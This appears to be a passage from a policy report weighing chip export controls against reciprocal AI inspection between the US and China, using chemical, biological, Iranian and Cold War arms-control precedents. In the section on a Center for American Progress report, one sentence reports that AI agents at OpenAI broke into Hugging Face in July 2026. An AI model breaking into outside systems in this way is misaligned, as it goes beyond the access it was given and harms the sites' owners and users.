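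The cartel worked because the strongest potential supplier of forbidden help had joined the enforcers, and because neither superpower was using the treaty to hold the other back. Neither condition holds for chip export controls, because their target is China, the second power, and Washington cannot recruit China to enforce controls against itself. The theory applies better to an arrangement in which the United States and China agree on limits for themselves and then withhold chips from every state that refuses inspection.

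### Chemicals

The Chemical Weapons Convention, unlike the NPT, has the same rules for every member. According to McCormack, 130 states signed it in Paris in January 1993, after negotiations so stagnant that many people had given up on them. It took effect in April 1997.

The convention sorts dangerous chemicals into three schedules. Those on Schedule 1 have little or no peaceful use, while industry uses those on Schedule 3 in large amounts. vLex's *Chemical Weapons Convention regulations*, a copy of the American rules, sets out how members must treat outsiders:

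| Schedule | Trade with countries outside the convention |
|---|---|
| 1 | No exports |
| 2 | Exports only with a certificate of end use at first, then no trade in either direction after 28 April 2000 |
| 3 | Exports only with a certificate of end use |

The three-year delay for Schedule 2 gave governments time to join before they lost any trade. The ban is permanent for those that stay out. CustomsMobile's *Prohibition on exports and imports of Schedule 2 chemicals* shows that it was still in the American rules in February 2026.

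Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention accept several kinds of inspection in return for normal trade. WFUNA's *WIMUNNY26 OPCW Study Guide* (2025) lists regular visits to declared military and industrial sites, challenge inspections that one member requests against another, and investigations of alleged use. A challenge inspection can go to any location in a member's territory. The convention's executive council can stop one only if three quarters of its members vote against it within 12 hours. Governments have been reluctant to request challenge inspections, and none had done so in the convention's first 28 years.

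Members also report their imports and exports, which lets officials compare the two sides of each sale. The figures often disagreed. According to the WTO, members agreed in 2008 to define "import" as physical movement into a country, partly to reduce the mismatches. Matching Nvidia's sales records with a Chinese declaration would raise similar problems, particularly for chips that cross several borders.

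The trade limits in the Chemical Weapons Convention put pressure even on the United States. The Senate was still debating ratification in early 1997, and the American chemical industry warned that it could lose as much as $600 million a year in exports if the country stayed out. The Senate approved the convention five days before it took effect. Membership has grown to 193 states, but most of them had no chemical weapons to hide, so most of that growth should not be credited to the trade limits. Egypt and North Korea have stayed out despite the limits.

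### Article XI and the Australia Group

Joining the Chemical Weapons Convention did not free a country from all export controls. Article XI commits members to the fullest possible exchange of chemicals and knowledge for peaceful purposes. But the Australia Group, a group of exporters, had been coordinating its own controls since 1985, after Iraq attacked Iran with chemical weapons made with materials from Western companies. The group kept its controls after the convention took effect and applied them to some convention members as well as to non-members.

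Developing countries complained that they had accepted inspection and still could not buy freely. Zanders writes that the Australia Group's insistence on a separate control system widened the rift between North and South. Developing countries appealed to Article XI of the Chemical Weapons Convention, while the group relied on Article I, which forbids members to help anyone make chemical weapons. The group said its licensing was consistent with Article XI because it blocked only assistance to banned activities. In a statement recorded by the Acronym Institute, it also claimed that its controls helped legitimate trade by reducing fears of proliferation.

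In 1992, before the Chemical Weapons Convention opened for signature, a British minister told Parliament that the Australia Group had undertaken to review its controls for consistency with the convention (Hansard, 1992). *The Australia Group and the Chemical Weapons Convention*, an editorial published before the convention took effect, suggested that the group could pass on its experience of export controls to the new inspection body, since the convention required such controls. Suppliers could in theory have handed over their role gradually, but the group continued. It has 42 countries and the European Union as members, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Fact Sheet* (2023).

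The quarrel didn't stop Iran, India, Pakistan or China from joining the convention. If they had stayed out, they would have lost trade and still faced the Australia Group's controls. Suppliers therefore got inspection without lifting every restriction, which is an encouraging precedent for keeping some chip controls under an AI agreement. But the remaining controls were narrow. A factory can usually carry on if it cannot buy one chemical reactor from Germany, whereas a company without access to advanced chips has trouble training a leading model.

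China also gave up little by accepting the Chemical Weapons Convention. It had nuclear weapons and so had little need for chemical ones, and the treaty also required the United States, which had far more of them, to destroy its stock. China has much more to lose from inspection of its AI, which is central to its economic and military plans.

### The biological protocol

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans biological weapons but does not provide for inspections. The Soviet Union signed it and then secretly built the largest biological weapons program in history. Russian President Boris Yeltsin admitted the program's existence in 1992. From 1995, members negotiated a protocol to add verification. In 2001 the chairman of the negotiations, Tibor Tóth, presented a draft that would have required countries to declare certain laboratories and factories, accept random visits to them, and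 allow investigations when another member suspected a violation.

Export controls divided the negotiators along the same lines as in the chemical convention. Article X of the Biological Weapons Convention promises exchange for peaceful purposes, but the Australia Group also controls germs and the equipment for growing them. Iran, China, Pakistan and others wanted the protocol to limit such controls or give buyers a way to challenge a refusal. Western governments would not let it override their export licensing. Tóth's draft was a compromise that left both sides somewhat unhappy, but most governments appeared willing to keep working from it.

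The United States, a leading supplier, rejected the approach in July 2001. American negotiators said the protocol would not catch cheats, because a weapons program can fit in a small laboratory and use the same equipment as a vaccine maker. They also said it would endanger trade secrets and reveal too much about American defenses against biological attack. The drug industry had lobbied hard about trade secrets. Weeks later, The New York Times reported that the government had been running secret biodefense projects, including work on a model of a Soviet germ bomb. American officials also feared that the protocol would weaken the Australia Group, but this seems to have been a secondary reason. In December 2001 the United States proposed ending the negotiators' mandate, and that year's review conference broke up without agreement.

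Disputes over export controls slowed the protocol talks and used up goodwill, but they did not decide the outcome. Even without the Australia Group, the United States would still have had secret laboratories to protect and a low opinion of the inspections. The protocol failed because the United States, which was itself withholding technology, would not accept the harm from disclosing its own secrets (T in the American condition above). An AI agreement could fail in the same way if American companies refused to admit inspectors.

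This case is hard to compare with China's because nobody was offering a single rival relief from controls in exchange for accepting inspection. Data centers are also easier to inspect than germs, since someone can grow a dangerous culture from a single vial.

### Iran's exchange of inspection for relief

Iran had belonged to the NPT since 1970, but in 2002 an opposition group exposed a secret enrichment plant at Natanz. The UN Security Council banned the sale of nuclear and missile technology to Iran from 2006. Iran had fewer than 200 centrifuges in 2003 and about 19,000 a decade later, so withholding the technology did not stop the program. The loss of money did hurt Iran. Its oil exports fell by about half after the United States and Europe sanctioned its banks and oil trade in 2012.

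In November 2013 Iran froze the most worrying parts of its nuclear program in return for limited sanctions relief, and the United States accepted that a final deal would let Iran enrich some uranium. Iran and the United States reached the full agreement in July 2015, together with China, Russia, Britain, France, Germany and the European Union.

Iran agreed to limit itself to about 6,000 centrifuges for ten years. For fifteen years, it would enrich uranium to no more than 3.67 percent (a bomb needs about 90 percent) and hold no more than 300 kilograms of it. Inspectors could track uranium from the mine onward and monitor the workshops that made centrifuge parts. If Iran refused them entry to a suspicious site, the dispute could last at most 24 days. An eight-member joint commission would decide it by at least five votes. The United States, Britain, France, Germany and the European Union together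 had five votes, so Iran could not block a visit even with Russian and Chinese support.

By January 2016, Iran had shipped out most of its enriched uranium and removed about two thirds of its centrifuges. The other parties did not lift their main nuclear sanctions until the day the IAEA confirmed this.

The agreement also created a procurement channel, which gave Iran a lawful way to buy sensitive goods. A company that wanted to sell Iran an item on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's lists applied through its government to the Security Council. A working group of the deal's participants reviewed the sale, and for dual-use goods Iran had to let the exporting country check how it used them. Buying a listed item outside the channel was a violation, whatever the item was for. A similar channel for chips would make smuggling easier to judge, because a Chinese firm could no longer say it had no legal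 way to buy them. Iran made little use of the channel, which received only a few dozen applications in its early years.

The snapback clause dealt with cheating. Normally the Security Council must vote to impose sanctions, and Russia or China can veto them. Under this clause, a participant could report a serious violation, and the old sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. Any permanent member could veto that vote. Russia and China had therefore agreed in advance to give up their power to block the return of sanctions on Iran.

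Iran had no equivalent means of enforcing the sanctions relief. In May 2018 President Trump withdrew the United States from the agreement and reimposed American sanctions, although the IAEA had repeatedly reported that Iran was complying. Most large European companies then left Iran to protect their American business. This is an example of the commitment problem, since Iran had carried out its side of the agreement first and a new president then withdrew the relief it had been promised in return.

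Iran waited a year and then reduced its compliance in steps. It exceeded the limits on uranium in 2019, ended the wider inspections in February 2021, began enriching to 60 percent that April and removed 27 IAEA cameras in June 2022. Inspectors had known how many centrifuges Iran was making, but after 2021 they could no longer tell, and the IAEA said it would not be able to reconstruct the record. Inspectors' knowledge therefore loses some of its value once they leave, and it would probably do so faster for data centers, whose owners replace chips every few years.

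Israel and the United States bombed Iran's enrichment sites in June 2025, and Iran suspended cooperation with the IAEA. Britain, France and Germany used the snapback clause that August, weeks before it expired, and UN sanctions returned in late September. Russia and China refused to recognize the sanctions. At the start of 2026, inspectors had not returned to the bombed enrichment plants and could not account for about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent.

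Iran accepted inspection in exchange for sanctions relief for a few years, but the arrangement collapsed after the relief was withdrawn. China was a party to the deal and has presumably drawn conclusions about how far to trust American promises. Iran is a poor model in most other respects. It depended on oil sales and foreign banks, and the countries imposing sanctions included China. The United States has far less leverage over the Chinese economy, and China can retaliate by restricting rare earth exports. Bombing a Chinese data center would also risk nuclear war. China would veto any UN sanctions against itself, so a snapback clause could cover only what the United States and its allies control directly.

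### When did denial bring acceptance?

In most cases where states accepted inspection, they could see how doing so would end or reduce the suppliers' restrictions. It also helped when suppliers were united and the state they were restricting was weak, but neither condition was enough.

| Case | Way out of denial | Suppliers | Position of the target | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most NPT members | Accept safeguards and trade normally | Both superpowers and most exporters | Weaker, often under a superpower's protection | Inspection of all peaceful nuclear activities |
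| Pakistan, 1970s | Open every facility, which would end its weapons program | Uncoordinated on dual-use parts | Weaker but determined | Nuclear weapons |
| India, 1974–2008 | The same until 2008, then partial inspection | Divided until 1992, with some later exceptions | Able to build reactors but short of uranium | Nuclear weapons and inspection of chosen civilian plants |
| Chemical convention | Join and accept inspection | Nearly every exporter, after 1997 | Mostly without chemical weapons | 193 members |
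| Iran, 2015 | Sanctions lifted after verified steps | United, including China and Russia | Dependent on oil sales and foreign banks | Inspection until relief ended |

The table somewhat overstates how well denial worked, because most countries that joined the NPT or the chemical convention never wanted the weapons. They gave up little by accepting inspection and would probably have done so for a modest reward. Countries that wanted weapons, or at least the option of having them, are a better test. Pakistan was poor and isolated and still refused. Iran accepted only after the other side had dropped its demand for zero enrichment, and India accepted once suppliers stopped asking it to disarm. In both cases, the denying states reduced their demands as well as offering relief.

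China currently has no way to get the chip controls lifted by accepting inspection. American officials have not said which controls they would lift if China opened its data centers. Writing such an offer would be easier than changing the other two conditions.

Suppliers are in some ways better placed to withhold chips than they were to withhold nuclear technology, because so few firms make the best chips and the machines that produce them. France could hold up the Nuclear Suppliers Group for years, whereas Japan and the Netherlands have gone along with many of the American chip restrictions. But no group that includes China's friends has agreed on the rules. Chinese companies also make chips and could sell them to any country the United States tried to exclude.

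China's strength limits the comparison with earlier cases, because none of the states that accepted inspection under pressure was nearly as powerful as the state applying it. India got the best terms by holding out until it had nuclear weapons and the United States wanted closer ties. China might reasonably expect to get better terms by holding out too, unless it runs short of something it can't make. Its closest equivalent to India's uranium shortage is a shortage of high-bandwidth memory, which the Chinese memory maker CXMT could end by producing fewer faulty chips.

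## Did Washington and Moscow agree to inspection while an embargo was in force?

The Soviet Union was the target of Western export controls most like China, because it was strong enough to refuse inspection for as long as it liked. It refused nearly all inspection for four decades. In December 1987 it signed a treaty that stationed American inspectors outside one of its missile factories, even though the West was still withholding strategic technology from it, as it had since 1950.

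### Controls first or disarmament first

In early 1946 the United States was the only country with atomic bombs. A committee under Dean Acheson, the under secretary of state, proposed an international authority that would have a world monopoly on the dangerous parts of atomic energy. The plan relied more on ownership than on inspectors. Only the authority could lawfully run such plants, so any national plant would be a violation. Bernard Baruch, a financier, presented a version of this plan to the United Nations on 14 June. His version added "immediate and certain" punishment for violators, which no member of the Security Council could veto, according to the Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control*.

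Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed banning atomic weapons. Countries would destroy all their finished and unfinished bombs within three months, according to Nuremberg.media's *Andrei Gromyko Proposes Banning Nuclear Weapons on Behalf of the USSR* (2021), an account sympathetic to Moscow. Governments would discuss how to check compliance only after the ban was in place.

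Either plan required one side to take a risk before the other did. Baruch's plan would have brought foreign officials into Soviet mines and laboratories while the United States still had its bombs. If Washington then backed out, Moscow would have revealed the location of its atomic program and received nothing in return. Gromyko's plan would have had the United States destroy its bombs before asking to inspect Soviet sites. If Moscow then refused, Washington would have lost the weapon it was counting on to offset the Soviet army in Europe. This is the commitment problem that Fearon described, and neither government offered a solution.

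A different order probably would not have worked. The Department of Energy's historians call the exchange at the UN "a debate in name only". A Soviet diplomat told Franklin Lindsay, one of Baruch's aides, that his country wanted to pursue its own policies without outside control. Lindsay concluded that the Russians would not accept inspection even if the United States stopped making bombs. Washington never tested this, because it did not consider any concession on the overall plan. In 1947 Moscow did propose periodic inspection of declared atomic plants, but Western governments thought this would miss hidden ones.

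Stalin also had a reason to wait, because his own crash program to build a bomb had been running since August 1945. General Leslie Groves, who had run the American bomb project and sat on Acheson's committee, thought the American monopoly might last 20 years, but it lasted four.

### Three inspections or seven

By the mid-1950s both countries were testing hydrogen bombs, and fallout had made the tests unpopular around the world. The two governments again disagreed about what should come first. Moscow wanted to stop testing before anyone built a monitoring system, and Washington wanted the system first. *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT* (Richards and Zavales, 1996) describes how the Soviet government unexpectedly gave way in 1957 and agreed to have control posts on its territory before it signed a treaty.

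The next summer, experts from both blocs met in Geneva and recommended a worldwide network of 160 to 170 monitoring posts on land. Instruments could easily detect explosions in the air or the sea, but they could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, so somebody would have to visit the doubtful sites. Soviet experts expected about 20 ambiguous events a year, and the Americans expected about 100.

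The two governments then spent five years haggling over the number of visits.

| Date | Annual inspections the United States wanted | Annual inspections the Soviet Union would accept |
|---|---|---|
| 1958 | Every suspicious event | Case by case, with a veto |
| April 1961 | 12 to 20 | 3 |
| 1962, before the Cuban crisis | Fewer than before | None |
| December 1962 | 8 to 10 | 2 or 3 |
| April 1963 | 7 | 2 or 3 |
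| July 1963 | None, for a ban that left out underground tests | None |

The American case for more visits was partly technical. After the Geneva meeting, American scientists calculated that a tester could muffle an explosion by a factor of 100 or more by setting it off in a huge cavern. According to the National Academies' *Nuclear Test Bans*, Soviet delegates dismissed such findings as attempts to prevent an agreement, and American opponents of a ban cited them as proof that nobody could verify one. President Kennedy also had to satisfy the Senate, the armed forces and the weapons laboratories.

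Moscow objected to inspection mainly because it feared espionage. In May 1960 Soviet forces had shot down an American U-2 spy plane, which ended a promising round of talks. The Soviet Union also had fewer long-range missiles than it wanted the world to believe, so it had good reason to keep foreigners from traveling around. In his *Letter to Chairman Khrushchev on Nuclear Testing* (1963), Kennedy offered to accept any reasonable precaution on the way to a site, as long as the inspectors could confirm where they were and examine the area. Khrushchev replied that inspection was unnecessary and that he had offered two or three visits only to get an agreement.

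He also resented the demand. In April 1963 the Soviet ambassador handed Attorney General Robert Kennedy a paper of about 25 pages that evidently came from Khrushchev. Robert Kennedy's *Memorandum From Attorney General Kennedy to President Kennedy* summarizes its complaints that the Americans wanted extra inspections to spy and were treating the Soviet Union as a second-class power. The paper also complained about spy flights, submarines in the Mediterranean and the strangling of Cuba's trade. The summary does not mention the Western embargo on the Soviet Union itself. Robert Kennedy may have left something out, but if Khrushchev had considered the embargo a serious obstacle, it would probably have come up.

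A misunderstanding made things worse. Soviet officials believed that an American negotiator had hinted at two to four visits, while the negotiator said the only figure he had mentioned was eight to ten. Khrushchev therefore seems to have thought he was accepting an American offer. Some participants saw five visits as the obvious compromise, but neither leader felt secure enough at home to propose it. Khrushchev told Western visitors that he had used up his influence with his colleagues to get them to agree to three.

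Even five might not have been enough. The United States wanted eight to ten unmanned seismic stations in the Soviet Union, and Khrushchev offered three. Moscow also wanted to fix the number of visits before the details, whereas Washington would not agree to a number until it knew what inspectors could do, according to a joint letter from Kennedy and the British prime minister in the State Department's *Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy* (1963). Washington's concern was sensible, since three thorough visits may reveal more than seven superficial ones.

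In July 1963 Khrushchev withdrew his offer of inspections, and negotiators finished a different treaty in ten days. It banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which each side could monitor from outside the other's territory, but allowed underground tests. Averell Harriman, who led the American team, guessed that Khrushchev's main purpose was to isolate China, according to the State Department's *Editorial Note*. Over the next three decades, six countries carried out more than 1,500 underground tests.

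Richards and Zavales find that by the late 1960s seismologists could monitor tests as well as Washington had wanted in 1963. But governments did not agree on a comprehensive ban until 1996, so better instruments were not enough. Daley (2026) applies this history to AI in *Proving the Negative* and describes the figures three and seven as political judgments about how much uncertainty a government should accept.

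### The embargo on computers

The United States and its allies used the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, or CoCom, to agree on what not to sell to communist countries. CoCom began work in Paris on 1 January 1950. It was not based on a treaty and had no power to punish anyone, and its decisions had to be unanimous. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Multilateral Export Control Policy* (1979), written for Congress, explains that members kept one list for munitions, one for atomic energy and one for industrial goods with military uses. The industrial list included computers, which CoCom had controlled since 1958. A company needed the committee's approval for each sale of an embargoed item.

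CoCom's embargo stayed in force through the arms agreements of the 1970s, but its members relaxed it. By one estimate, the embargo list shrank from 285 items in January 1952 to 149 in March 1976. The value of approved exceptions rose from $56 million in 1971 to $124 million in 1972, the year of the first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) agreements, and to $214 million in 1977. Computers made up much of this, with approved sales rising from $21 million in 1971 to $168 million in 1977.

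Cain's *Computers and the Cold War* describes how Washington kept Britain in the system by letting it export its slower computers while strictly controlling the faster ones. American policy on Nvidia's H20 and H200 follows the same idea. The United States was also the committee's strictest member. In 1977 the committee rejected 31 of 1,087 requests, and the United States had objected to 30 of those 31.

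The arms agreements of the 1970s did not bring American inspectors into the Soviet Union. Each side used satellites and other intelligence to check the SALT limits, and promised not to interfere with the other's monitoring. A 1976 treaty on peaceful nuclear explosions did provide for foreign observers at some of the largest blasts, but it did not take effect until 1990. This record shows that rivals can agree to limits checked from outside during an embargo, which is less than agreeing to inspection.

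Export decisions and arms talks were largely separate. In July 1978 President Carter refused to let the American company Sperry-Univac sell a computer to Tass, the Soviet news agency. He reversed the decision in April 1979, when the sale was already going to a French competitor. He signed the second SALT treaty that June. Soviet leaders did not make the treaty conditional on the computer sale.

Moscow also had ways around the embargo. The Insider reports that looser controls in the 1970s helped the KGB set up a network of front companies to buy Western military technology. ChinaTalk's *The Cold War History of Export Controls* nevertheless judges that CoCom worked. Part of the reason may be that the Soviet Union traded little with the West, whereas China trades with almost everyone. The Jamestown Foundation's *Can Export Controls Win a New Cold War* points out that Stalin had kept his bloc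 out of the Marshall Plan, the American aid program for rebuilding Europe, and that this isolation made the controls easier to enforce.

### Toshiba and the missile treaty

The worst breach of the embargo became public in 1987. A subsidiary of the Japanese company Toshiba had sold the Soviet Union large milling machines that could shape submarine propellers, and the Norwegian arms maker Kongsberg had supplied the computers that controlled them. American officials said the machines had helped make Soviet submarines quieter and harder to find. How much they helped is disputed, because some quieter submarines had appeared before the machines arrived.

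Members of Congress responded by smashing a Toshiba radio with sledgehammers outside the Capitol, and Toshiba's chairman and president resigned. Japan raised the maximum prison sentence for illegal exports from three years to five. In 1988 Congress barred the two companies most directly involved from selling to the American government or exporting to the United States for three years.

In the same months, American and Soviet negotiators were completing the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, which Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev signed on 8 December 1987. The treaty banned all ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometers. By mid-1991 the Soviet Union had destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846.

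The treaty gave both sides the same inspection rights:

- Inspectors visited declared bases to check the opening count of missiles, watched the missiles' destruction, and returned to confirm that the bases had closed.
- For 13 years after that count, each side could also make short-notice visits to declared sites: 20 a year for three years, then 15 a year for five and 10 a year for five, or 185 in all. Once the inspectors had named a site, their hosts had nine hours to get them there.
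- Each side could keep up to 30 inspectors at the gate of one factory in the other country. The Americans went to Votkinsk, west of the Urals, and the Soviet inspectors to Magna, Utah.

The Votkinsk plant had made the SS-20, which the treaty banned, and was still making the SS-25, an intercontinental missile that the treaty allowed. The two looked alike in their shipping containers, so the Americans installed the X-ray sensor mentioned earlier. The Americans counted and measured what left through the gate but had no right to enter the production halls. Neither side could demand entry to a site the other had not declared.

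Gorbachev had several reasons to accept such terms in 1987. The United States had been stationing Pershing II missiles in West Germany since late 1983. They could reach Soviet territory in about ten minutes, and the treaty removed them. He also wanted to spend less on the military, and secrecy had become harder to defend at home after the Chernobyl accident of April 1986. In September 1986 his government agreed to inspections of large military exercises in Europe.

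Moscow had also become less afraid of what inspectors might find. In 1960 they might have discovered how few missiles it had, but by 1987 its nuclear forces were roughly equal to the American ones. Daley notes that some strategic arms agreements rest partly on accepting such parity.

Inspection spread to nuclear tests. The Reagan administration had rejected two test treaties from the 1970s because it thought it could not verify them, but in 1987 it began negotiating new verification protocols, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty*. In 1988 American scientists measured an explosion at the Soviet test site in Kazakhstan, and Soviet scientists measured one in Nevada.

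The embargo continued throughout. In August 1990 the Heritage Foundation, a conservative American think tank, still listed supercomputers and advanced sensors among the goods CoCom should keep from Moscow. The members did not disband the committee until March 1994, more than two years after the Soviet Union dissolved.

### Why chips are a harder case than missiles

The Soviet record shows that a government can admit inspectors from a country that is denying it technology. Moscow agreed to do so in the year that Washington was most determined to enforce the embargo, and got no promise of relief in return. But the embargo was 37 years old by then and had not helped to produce an agreement on inspection in 1963 or 1979. Gorbachev's arrival explains the timing much better than anything CoCom did.

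The treaty was also unusually easy to separate from the embargo, because it covered missiles, which the West had not been selling to Moscow. An American inspector at the Votkinsk gate could count SS-25s for years without learning whether the factory contained a smuggled Japanese machine tool. CoCom therefore added almost nothing to t, the harm that the Soviet Union expected from disclosure. By contrast, an inspector in a Chinese data center would be counting the embargoed goods themselves, including any smuggled ones.

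A ban is also easier to check than a limit. Once the Soviet Union had destroyed its SS-20s, a single working one anywhere on its territory would have proved a violation. Nobody proposes to ban AI chips, so finding one would not show that anyone had broken an agreement. The 1963 test ban negotiators could also leave out underground tests and still stop the fallout, but an AI agreement that left out everything inside a building would cover very little.

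Technical progress may not make this easier. Daley argues that as AI gets better at analyzing monitoring data, it will detect more violations but also reveal more secrets unrelated to compliance. He thinks advance warning of large training runs would be a more realistic goal than a cap. Even that would appeal to the leading country only if it did not expect its lead to become permanent.

The United States and China also lack the parity that Washington and Moscow had in 1987. The United States has several times as much computing power as China, which puts it closer to its position in 1946. Atomic energy in 1946 is also the nearest Cold War parallel to chips, because Washington wanted to inspect the same technology it was withholding. Weeks after Baruch presented his plan, Congress passed a law that stopped the sharing of atomic secrets even with Britain. The law probably wasn't why the plan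 failed, since Moscow wanted a bomb in any case and had spies inside the American project. But it meant that the Soviet Union could not expect American help with atomic energy until the whole plan was in operation.

The West sometimes had embargoed computers monitored inside the Soviet Union. In the early 1970s the British company ICL sold two large computers to a physics institute at Serpukhov, near Moscow, and Washington agreed on condition that ICL could check how the institute used them. This is a closer precedent for chips than any missile treaty, but it was a small exception. The National Research Council's *Dual-Use Technologies and Export Control in the Post-Cold War Era* (1994) says that CoCom's controls assumed Soviet agencies would try to divert technology and relied very little on Soviet cooperation. The institute accepted the checks to get computers it could not otherwise buy,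 and it had nothing to hide about their origin. A Chinese company that already has smuggled chips would gain less from such an offer and would have more to explain about where its chips came from.

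## When should denial give way to reciprocal monitoring?

The British sale of computers to Serpukhov was a small-scale exchange of relief from export controls for monitoring. Washington could try something similar with China. It could also keep the chip controls and seek no deal, keep them until China signs one, or loosen them first and hope that trust follows.

### Four policies

President Trump argued against seeking a deal after the September 2026 summit. "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other," he said, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, and he put the American lead at a year or more. Scher and Thiergart (2024), who work on verification, accept part of this argument in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*. They say that international cooperation may be unnecessary if strong export controls and very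 strong security around model weights preserve the American lead, because Washington could then govern the most advanced AI through domestic law, at least in the short term. But the lead may be short. 80,000 Hours measured it at six and a half months, and if China caught up, Washington would lose its advantage and have no inspectors in China.

Goldstein and Salib, who would threaten to throttle China's chip supply, offer the best case for keeping the controls until China signs. This keeps the threat available, along with the reward of lifting the controls, until the talks end. But China would have to commit to the whole package before it received anything, much as the Baruch Plan required of the Soviet Union, and relief from the controls could lose value during the talks.

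A step-by-step exchange requires less of each side at the start. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) recommends approaching its proposed agreement this way, beginning with transparency and confidence-building. It notes that arms control has usually developed in stages, and that governments can take the early steps before they have the political will for the later ones. But any quarrel can stop the process halfway, as American arms sales to Taiwan stopped the nuclear talks in 2024.

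Jensen Huang is the best-known American advocate of selling more chips, though he argues that sales create leverage rather than trust. Chinese negotiators came closest to proposing chip sales as a way to build trust, in Geneva in 2024. Washington has since tried a limited version of this with the H200 and got no inspection in return, but it asked for none and tightened other controls in the same year, so this was not a fair test. There are also ways to build trust that concede less. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* proposes one that involves no chips: the two governments would regularly compare how they identify and handle particular dangers, which it calls "not a negotiation at all".

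### Founder, customer or target

Existing proposals give China very different roles. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the United States and China would be the two founding members of a governing council that acts only by consensus, and each could veto the decisions of the technical body beneath it. The council would also approve challenge inspections, so as Article III is worded, either country could apparently block a surprise inspection of its own territory. Each would still monitor the other through its intelligence services.

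The draft keeps denial but directs it at outsiders. Only members could own or operate AI chips that might lead to superintelligence, and they would withhold chips and chipmaking equipment from everyone else. In return, both founders would accept severe limits. The draft bans training runs above 10²⁴ operations, a hundredth of the illustrative limit used earlier and about a quarter of what DeepSeek's R1 model took. Any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s would have to be in a monitored facility. The threshold in the November rule on rented chips is about 47 times higher. At 40 percent of their rated speed, 16 H100s would need five years to reach the banned level. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their plan gives up the American lead, could leak sensitive information, and lacks political support in either country.

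Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes a Secure Chips Agreement that would let China buy advanced chips if an international agency certified that it regulates its leading AI developers properly. Countries without a certificate could not import the chips. Suppliers would start with a registry that gives each chip a unique identity, then add random audits, then build checks into the chips themselves. Belfield thinks suppliers could enforce this more easily than nuclear controls because many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three companies, while each dual-use good on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers.

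His plan depends on countries wanting to import chips, and he wrote it more than a year before Beijing turned away the H200. He also proposes that the United States and its allies train the most advanced models in a joint project, which would seek agreements with adversaries only in its fifth and last phase. China could therefore qualify to buy chips and still be excluded from that project.

Cullen O'Keefe's "Chips for Peace" (2024), named after Eisenhower's Atoms for Peace program for sharing civilian nuclear technology, proposes that member countries regulate their own advanced AI, share its benefits, and prevent outsiders from undercutting them, partly by withholding chips. O'Keefe wants the United States and its allies to lead, so China would begin as a target of these restrictions. Washington has started to organize suppliers along similar lines, but without offering to share the benefits.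 According to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026), nine countries joined the United States in November in declaring that they would act against theft and smuggling of AI technology. Taiwan, which supplies the best chips, and the Netherlands, which supplies the machines that make them, were not among the nine.

Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), from a left-leaning Washington think tank, argues that the two governments need only self-interest to start talking. The Chinese Communist Party wants above all to stay in power, and a rogue AI that caused nationwide chaos would threaten its rule. The think tank suspects that Beijing considers an American company the likeliest source of such a system. In July 2026, AI agents at OpenAI had broken into Hugging Face, a site where developers share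 models. The think tank wanted American officials to open the September talks with a technical briefing on that attack, then work toward five results:

- an emergency channel for urgent safety concerns;
- a shared definition of a "genuine security threat";
- a working group with a date for its next meeting;
- a joint declaration that both sides should publish research on controlling AI;
- a joint statement by the two presidents.

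None of these involves inspecting a data center or relaxing a chip control. The think tank also warns against letting complaints about export controls dominate the talks. China would help found the dialogue while remaining the target of the controls.

The same report discusses a post in which China's state broadcaster, CCTV, appeared to set conditions for the talks. One was that Washington first prove that its rules bind American companies, including through outside audits. The post was partly an attack on Anthropic, so it may have been more a debating point than an offer. But CCTV did ask for checks on American developers, which any reciprocal monitoring would have to include.

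Melanie Sisson of Brookings and Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University in Shanghai published another set of proposals that month, described in The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*. Sisson wants only humans to be able to start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's nuclear command systems or important infrastructure. Jiang wants a ban on AI deciding on its own to use nuclear weapons, a military hotline for AI incidents, and a shared definition of "meaningful human control" so that the two countries cannot use the term for different levels of autonomy. The reported proposals treat China as an equal founder of the safeguards and do not cover chips or data centers.

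According to Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026), both experts belong to a dialogue that began in 2019 and has been sustained by "mutual interest, not mutual trust." Neither government endorsed the experts' proposals, but the understanding on military AI that Bessent announced in November was close to what they had proposed.

| Proposal | What happens to the chip controls | China's role |
|---|---|---|
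| Draft superintelligence agreement | Members aim them at non-members | Founder with a veto |
| Secure Chips Agreement | Certified countries can import | Customer |
| Chips for Peace | Members keep them against outsiders | Target at first |
| Center for American Progress | They stay in place and mostly off the agenda | Founder of the talks, target of the controls |
| US-Chinese experts | Not covered | Founder |

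China joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1992 as one of its five recognized nuclear-weapon states, so it would probably insist on being a founder of any AI verification agreement. Of the five proposals, only the draft superintelligence agreement would make China a founder and stop treating it as a target. It would also require by far the most inspection.

### What changes while Washington waits

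In the earlier example of the acceptance condition, China thought it had a 50% chance of receiving relief and needed two thirds of the controls lifted, while the United States was willing to lift up to three quarters. Now suppose Chinese chips improve, so the value of the controls falls by a third each year for both countries, and nothing else changes.

| Delay | Share of controls China needs lifted | Share the United States would lift | Is a deal possible? |
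|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67% | Up to 75% | Yes |
| One year | 100% | Up to 100% | Barely |
| Two years | More than 100% | Up to 100% | No |

China needs relief worth 5 to accept a deal, because the disclosure cost is 20 and it saves only 15 by not racing. After two years, full relief is worth 6.7 to China, which at even odds counts for only 3.3. Less intrusive inspection could make up the difference. If researchers cut the disclosure cost to about 18 in those two years, a deal would again be possible, and at 15 China would not need any relief.

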